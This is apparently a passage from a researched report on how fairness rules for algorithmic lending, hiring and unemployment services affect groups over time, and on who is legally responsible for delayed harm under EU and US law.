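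Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used records from 1978 to 2004 to compare 36,030 workplaces that came under affirmative action regulation as federal contractors, and later left it, with workplaces that never had a contract. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. Five years after it, the share in the regulated workplaces was about 0.8 percentage points higher, from a starting level of roughly 14%. In the five years after the regulation stopped applying to them, the share rose by another 0.8 points, though growth slowed from about 0.32 points a year to 0.17.

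Firms might have persisted because they hoped for another contract. Miller checked this and found that former contractors that later won another contract persisted no more than those that didn't.

Better incentives for workers can't explain much of the result either, since one employer's legal duties hardly change the value of training across a whole city. Miller proposes that the regulation led employers to invest in better screening, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and links with schools. Having paid for these, they kept using them. This would amount to improving the test instead of lowering the cut-off. His evidence is only suggestive, and he can't rule out other causes, such as employers revising their beliefs about Black workers.

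Other evidence is less encouraging. An earlier study by Kurtulus found an initial effect of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within four years. Miller argues that such studies understate the effect because their comparison group includes former contractors, which the regulation still influences. When courts ended hiring quotas in American police departments, the gains lasted but stopped growing. *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?* reports that businesses owned by minorities and women gradually shrank after states banned affirmative action in their own contracting. One likely reason for the contrast is that those programmes brought the businesses sales, which can stop when the programme ends, while the regulation Miller studied changed how employers hire.

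Miller's study tests a policy that people carried out, so its findings apply only partly to algorithms. An employer that meets a parity rule by changing a cut-off in its software makes no investment and can reverse the change as soon as the rule lapses.

### Sorting people who are out of work

Public employment services have the algorithms closest to those in the theory. Several already predict who will stay unemployed for a long time. In Flanders, the service uses these predictions to contact those at highest risk first. Austria's service developed a system that sorts job-seekers into those with good, middling and poor prospects. The service planned to concentrate support on the middle group, arguing that the others would either find work anyway or gain little from help. The system used care obligations as an input only for women.

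Scher and colleagues built a model inspired by the Austrian system but did not study the system itself. Each simulated job-seeker has two skills. Employers see both, but the employment service sees only one, along with the person's group. The service predicts each person's prospects from how long earlier job-seekers took to find work. Those with poor predicted prospects get longer training, which keeps them off the job market for five rounds.

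When the prediction used group membership, the skill gap between the groups narrowed under every tested way of distributing help. Without group membership, the gap mostly stayed the same. This is probably because the prediction that uses group membership sends more of the disadvantaged group to the longer training. But 10–20% of the people it labelled as having poor prospects had good ones, and would have been labelled correctly if they had belonged to the other group. That share roughly doubled if employers also discriminated.

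The model measures the gap only among people still looking for work, so the gap can shrink just because skilled members of the advantaged group find jobs and leave. The model also assumes there are enough jobs for everyone with the right skills. It gives Austrian officials a reason to check for wrong labels, but it doesn't estimate how many there would be.

### Real records, simulated rules

Zezulka and Genin (2024) get closer to a real forecast in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, which uses Swiss records of people who registered as unemployed in 2003, when caseworkers chose who went on which programme. Among the 32,148 people in the test sample, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

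Their method splits the future rate of long-term unemployment into three parts:

P_new(Y | A) = Σ P_old(Y | A, X, D) × P_old(X | A) × P_new(D | A, X)

Y is long-term unemployment, A is gender, X is everything else on record about a person, and D is the programme they attend. The sum runs over all combinations of X and D. The first two parts come from the old records, and the new rule changes only the last part, which is who gets which programme. Suppose women with a certain background have a 50% risk without a computer course and a 39% risk with one. If the old rule sent 10% of them on the course, their overall risk was 48.9%. A new rule that sends 40% would reduce it to 45.6%.

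Zezulka and Genin estimated what each programme would do for each person, then simulated different rules for filling the places. The table shows results for the Flemish approach when each person gets the most effective programme that still has room.

| Places | Risk score | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | No fairness constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| As in 2003 | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
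| Five times as many | No fairness constraint | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Equalising true positive rates left women worse off in both cases. A "positive" prediction here means a high risk of long-term unemployment, and it moves a person up the queue for help. Women's actual risk was higher, so the unconstrained scores gave them more of the good places. The constraint made women's scores more like men's, and some of those places went to men. Demographic parity also produced a larger gap than no constraint.

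The Austrian approach, which puts people at medium risk first, was no more efficient than the Flemish one. With the 2003 number of places, both led to an overall long-term unemployment rate of 38.6%, but the Austrian approach left a slightly larger gender gap of 3.4 points. This weakens the main argument for giving less help to people with the poorest prospects.

These are still forecasts of what would happen under rules that nobody applied. They assume that the records capture everything that affected both a caseworker's choice and a person's chances, and that a programme would work as well with five times as many places. The second assumption fails if a course helps one person get a job that another would have had. The study also uses the same estimates to choose each person's programme and to judge the result, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of choosing well. The finding that the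 fairness constraints cause harm is more reliable, because the harm also appeared when people were assigned to programmes at random. But the differences are small with the number of places available in 2003, and the published rates have no margins of error.

Zezulka and Genin also assume there is no feedback, so that next year's unemployed look like this year's. To check that, they would need data from a service that had used such a rule. They recommend assigning some people at random so that researchers can evaluate the policy afterwards. A service with too few course places could draw lots among people with similar risk scores and compare how women and men fared a year later. Repeating this every year would also show whether the people using the service were changing.

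## Who answers for harm that appears later?

Often nobody answers for harm that appears later. Discrimination law mostly concerns how a rule affects the people currently subject to it. The laws that might cover later harm have weakened since 2025 or don't apply yet, and proving delayed harm takes evidence that few institutions keep.

### A wider gap five years after approval

Suppose a bank raises its cut-off score from 600 to 620 for everyone in January 2021. A regulator confirms that the new rule satisfies equal opportunity and approves it. By January 2026, the gap between the average scores of groups A and B has grown from 50 points to 70. That alone doesn't show that the rule widened the gap, because the gap might have grown just as much with a cut-off of 600.

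Investigators therefore need to estimate what would have happened under the old rule. Suppose the bank introduced the 620 cut-off only in the north and kept 600 in the south, then replaced both with the same new model in 2023. The table gives the gap among all adult residents, because the bank's records would omit people who had stopped applying.

| Region | Gap in 2021 | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 2026 |
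|---|---|---|---|
| North (620, then the new model) | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| South (600, then the new model) | 50 | 53 | 64 |

If the two regions would otherwise have changed in the same way, 14 of the north's 20 extra points would have appeared without the 620 rule, perhaps because a recession hit group A harder. The rule caused the other 6. Only 2 of those had appeared when the bank retired the rule, and the remaining 4 built up while the bank applied the new model to two populations that already differed. The first developer can reply that nobody was using its product by then, and the second can reply that its model treated both regions alike.

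The estimate is wrong if something else happened only in the north, such as a factory closing. One way to check is to look at who fell behind. The two cut-offs lead to different decisions only for people with scores from 600 to 619, so they should have suffered most of the direct damage. If members of A with scores of 500 or 750 fell behind just as much, the factory is a more likely cause. The bank could have made such coincidences easier to rule out by assigning the cut-offs to many branches at random.

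Responsibility is even harder to assign when more than one lender is involved. Suppose a woman borrows from two banks in the same month, and either loan alone would have pushed her into default. Each bank can truthfully say that she would have defaulted even without its loan. If the law holds a bank responsible only when the default would not have happened without its loan, neither bank is responsible.

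The evidence may also be gone by the time the harm appears. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, but people have five years from a violation to sue. The bank could lawfully have deleted its early 2021 applications by the spring of 2023, long before anyone measured a gap of 70 points.

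### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring and university admissions. If such a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

This clearly covers a policing system that retrains on incidents its own patrols discovered. It is less clear whether it covers changes in people, though on a broad reading it might. If a biased refusal lowers a woman's credit score and the system uses that score when she next applies, its output has influenced a later input. But the article is about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which favours a narrower reading limited to contaminated data.

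Even on the broad reading, Article 15's feedback provision would not apply to the bank's 620 rule, because the rule never learned anything after its release. The provision also might not apply to unbiased decisions that widen a gap between groups, such as accurately refusing people who then fall further behind. It might also miss people who stop applying, since they provide no input.

Two other duties could help. Under Article 72, developers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including data from the institutions that use it. They do this to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which is a narrower test than whether group A is better or worse off. A developer could pass it without tracking what happens to refused applicants.

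Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using them. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and lenders that score individuals. They must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, and what they will do if that harm occurs. They must also update the assessment when it goes out of date, which could happen because the population has changed. But Article 27 doesn't require anyone to measure the harm five years later, and most private employers are exempt.

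None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### The American retreat from judging effects

Disparate-impact liability in American law seems better suited to delayed harm. It lets a person challenge a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in employment in 1971, and Regulation B applied the idea to lending from 1977 as the "effects test".

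In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), stating that the effects test does not apply under ECOA. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

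The CFPB argues that ECOA's text refers to discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex and never mentions effects. It also worries that lenders afraid of liability would start considering race when they design their rules. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received came from individuals, and a majority of all commenters opposed the change. Many opponents argued that people need the effects test more now that lenders increasingly use complex AI systems.

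Opponents of an intent requirement have a strong point when harm is delayed. A lender can still break the law by deliberately using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race, but hardly anyone adopts a cut-off in order to widen a gap five years later. If liability requires intent, nearly all the harms in the dynamic models are lawful.

The courts may still disagree with the CFPB, since the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows claims based on effects. On 29 October 2026, two organisations sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second such case.

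Mortgage applicants have separate protection because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. The 2015 decision also requires plaintiffs to show that a particular policy caused the disparity, which brings back the problem of the north and the south. In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed repealing its regulations on disparate-impact claims and leaving the standard to the courts. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that this would keep the protection but make it harder to enforce.

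### Hiring, and the loss of a long record

Claims based on effects are more secure in employment because Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Federal agencies can decline to bring such cases, but they can't abolish the right to sue.

An employer also can't make a rule safe from legal challenge just by keeping it for a long time. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the city had adopted a cut-off score for a firefighters' exam and kept hiring from the same results for years. Black applicants who scored below the cut-off complained too late to challenge its adoption, but the Supreme Court ruled that they could challenge each later use of it. But an applicant can complain only about the rule's effect on selection, so someone who never trained because the job seemed out of reach still has no obvious claim.

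The usual test of that effect is static. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in 1978 federal guidelines, a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. An employer that selects 40% of applicants from B and 34% from A passes, since 34 is 85% of 40. It passes even if half of A's qualified members have stopped applying. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, now plans to rescind its part of these guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

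The agency's plan to end employers' annual reports on the race and sex of their workers may matter more for delayed harm. The agency voted to propose this in July 2026, as Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* describes, and it considers the reports unnecessary and possibly unconstitutional. Miller used records from these reports to follow federal contractors for 26 years. Without them, researchers would struggle to find out whether a hiring rule introduced in 2026 had changed anything by 2036. Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* reports that Colorado has its own reporting requirement, which uses the federal format, but a state's reports can't replace a national series.

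### Colorado between two laws

Colorado came closest to requiring repeated checks of automated decisions. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to growing worries about overregulation, and cites the EU's agreement to delay its own AI Act as another sign of those worries.

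The replacement law, signed in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). In December 2026, neither the old law nor its replacement is in force. The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, but still requires companies to keep records and tell people about automated decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The records may be the most useful part for anyone investigating delayed harm, if companies keep them long enough.

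Other states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and in September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026).

Mortgage lenders have sued to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). They are right that the two kinds of law can conflict, but lenders have other options, such as changing the cut-off for everyone or dropping a variable that adds little accuracy and excludes many people from one group.

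### Remedies a lender may not use

Federal law rules out many of the remedies in the lending models because they set a separate cut-off for each group. A credit-scoring system may use age under certain conditions, but no other protected characteristic. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

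An exception used to let lenders set up special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow, and limit those programmes to a particular group. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The ban does not cover programmes run by non-profit organisations.

Lenders may still encourage one group to apply, since the CFPB explicitly permits advertising aimed at a particular group. That could help with the problem in Palit and colleagues' simulator, where women gradually stopped asking for loans, but nothing obliges lenders to do it. Under the new rule, discouragement is illegal only if it consists of words or images suggesting that the lender would treat applicants worse because of a protected characteristic. The rule therefore doesn't cover a woman who gives up because the bank refused all her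 friends. Rouzer adds that the older, broader version had stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when they opened branches or advertised.

One surviving duty is close to monitoring a population. A lender that uses age in its scoring system must periodically check that the system still predicts risk. The CFPB suggests comparing recent applicants with the population on which the lender validated the system. If members of group A had stopped applying, that comparison could show the change. But outside mortgages, lenders are generally not allowed to ask about race or sex, so they might see the change without knowing whom it affected.

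### What a simulation can prove

A regulator could ask for a forecast before approving a rule. The simulation tool *FairSense* lets a developer list possible designs and ways the population might respond. It then simulates each combination repeatedly, until the average result is precise enough, and ranks the choices by how much they affect unfairness over time.

Its three case studies had very different results.

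| Case | Combinations tested | Most influential factor | Share of variation it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, Black and white borrowers | 768 | Whether the bank maximizes profit or follows equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores, men and women | 168 | Type of machine learning model | 97% |
| Predictive policing, city districts | 105 | Share of crimes discovered outside predicted hot spots | 69% |

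In the opioid case, doctors use a score to decide who can safely take strong painkillers. The average gap between men's and women's scores rose from about 0.3% to 2.9%, mostly because of a technical choice that a developer might make without thinking about fairness. In the policing case, the measure of unequal patrols rose from 0.7% to 21.5%.

In its lending result, *FairSense* calls the profit-maximizing bank fairer in the long term because the gap in approval rates grew less under that bank. But the measure subtracts the starting gap, so a bank whose gap grows from 30 points to 31 scores better than one whose gap grows from 5 to 12. A regulator would want to see the size of the gap as well as its growth.

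*FairSense* did not test its forecasts against real outcomes. It reports that its results agree with earlier work, including Liu and colleagues' lending model. This agreement is weak support for the forecasts, because *FairSense* took much of its lending set-up from that model and used the same credit data.

A simulation therefore can't prove that the 620 rule caused 6 points of the gap. It could prove that the bank had reason to expect such an effect, which matters if liability depends on foreseeable harm. To prove this, the regulator would need the bank's original assumptions, code and results, stored where nobody could revise them. It would also need evidence for the assumed responses, such as data on how refused applicants' scores had changed.

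### What a running monitor can prove

Once a system is in use, software can measure its fairness after every decision. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that do this without needing access to the model. They use the stream of applicants and decisions to update an estimate of, say, the difference in approval rates, with a margin of error. Each update took less than a millisecond in tests on simulated lending and college admissions.

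The margin of error shrinks as decisions accumulate. As a rough guide, a standard statistical bound puts the measured difference in approval rates within about 9 percentage points of the true difference with 1,000 applicants from each group, and within 1 point with 100,000 from each, at 95% confidence. A small employer may never make enough decisions for a useful estimate.

A regulator also has to decide whether the 95% applies to each check separately or to all of them together. Suppose it checks a bank every month for five years. If each check has a 5% chance of being wrong, about three of the 60 could be wrong, and the regulator might act on one of those. Henzinger and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which has a 95% chance of being right at every moment. Its margins are wider, but a bank could not dismiss a bad result as one of the errors expected in 60 checks.

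The main limitation of these monitors is that they assume the probabilities behind the decisions stay the same, whereas delayed harm comes from changes in the population. Suppose a bank makes the same number of decisions each year, with no gap for four years and a gap of 20 points in the fifth. An estimate based on all five years would be about 4 points. Some of the same researchers have built a separate monitor for populations that change in response to decisions, but it lacks the stricter guarantee.

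A monitor could prove that a disparity existed among applicants over a certain period, which would establish when a regulator could have known about it. It couldn't identify the cause. To check demographic parity, it needs a dated record of each applicant's group and the bank's decision. To check equal opportunity, it also needs evidence of who would have repaid, either from outside sources or from randomly approving people the bank would normally refuse.

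### When every lender passes and the market fails

Both tools usually cover only one institution. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) distinguishes the fairness of each firm from the fairness of the whole market, where a person succeeds if any lender approves them.

Two groups can have unequal access to loans even when every lender satisfies equal opportunity. Suppose each of 20 lenders independently approves 30% of the qualified applicants in both group A and group B. If members of B apply to all 20, 99.9% of the qualified ones get a loan, since 1 − 0.7²⁰ is 0.999. If members of A apply to only three, because each application takes time and can lower their credit score, 65.7% of the qualified ones get a loan. An audit of any single lender would not find this gap of 34 percentage points.

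Ray and colleagues simulated this with 20 lenders and 100,000 people. The gap in true positive rates grew when the disadvantaged group applied to only three lenders, and shrank again when its members chose among the ten most lenient. In a smaller simulation over 50 rounds, adding a second lender also narrowed the gap, because one lender often approved good borrowers whom the other had missed.

That benefit depends on lenders making different mistakes. If all 20 used the same model, a woman refused by one would be refused by all, and applying more widely wouldn't help. Ray and colleagues also found that when lenders had very high cut-offs, judging the disadvantaged group more accurately widened the gap, because the earlier errors had led lenders to approve some good borrowers from that group.

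An audit of this kind could prove that a market is unequal even though each firm complies with the law. A regulator would have to link each person's applications, decisions and repayments across lenders, and add their race or sex. Federal Reserve staff did part of this for their 2007 report, so it is possible, but no single lender could do it. The audit wouldn't show who is responsible. If the inequality arises because members of A apply to too few lenders, the government is better placed than any bank to make applications cheaper.

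### Settling responsibility in advance

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if the regulator had prepared for them in 2021. It could have approved the 620 rule on condition that the bank file a forecast, keep the old cut-off in some randomly chosen branches, and store its records for seven years. It could also have required the bank to explain or repair, for example, any difference of more than 5 points between the two sets of branches. The bank would then answer for the 6 points and not for the 14 that a recession would have caused anyway. It would have remained responsible after changing models in 2023, because its duty would not depend on which model it used.

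Under such conditions, some people would face a different cut-off by chance, and the bank would hold sensitive data about them for years. A more serious objection is that a bank liable for what happens to its customers can protect itself by choosing different customers. If lending in group A's neighbourhoods carries a risk of penalties, closing the branches there may be the cheapest way to comply. The regulator would therefore have to measure the gap among everyone in the area the bank served in 2021, including people it has since stopped serving.
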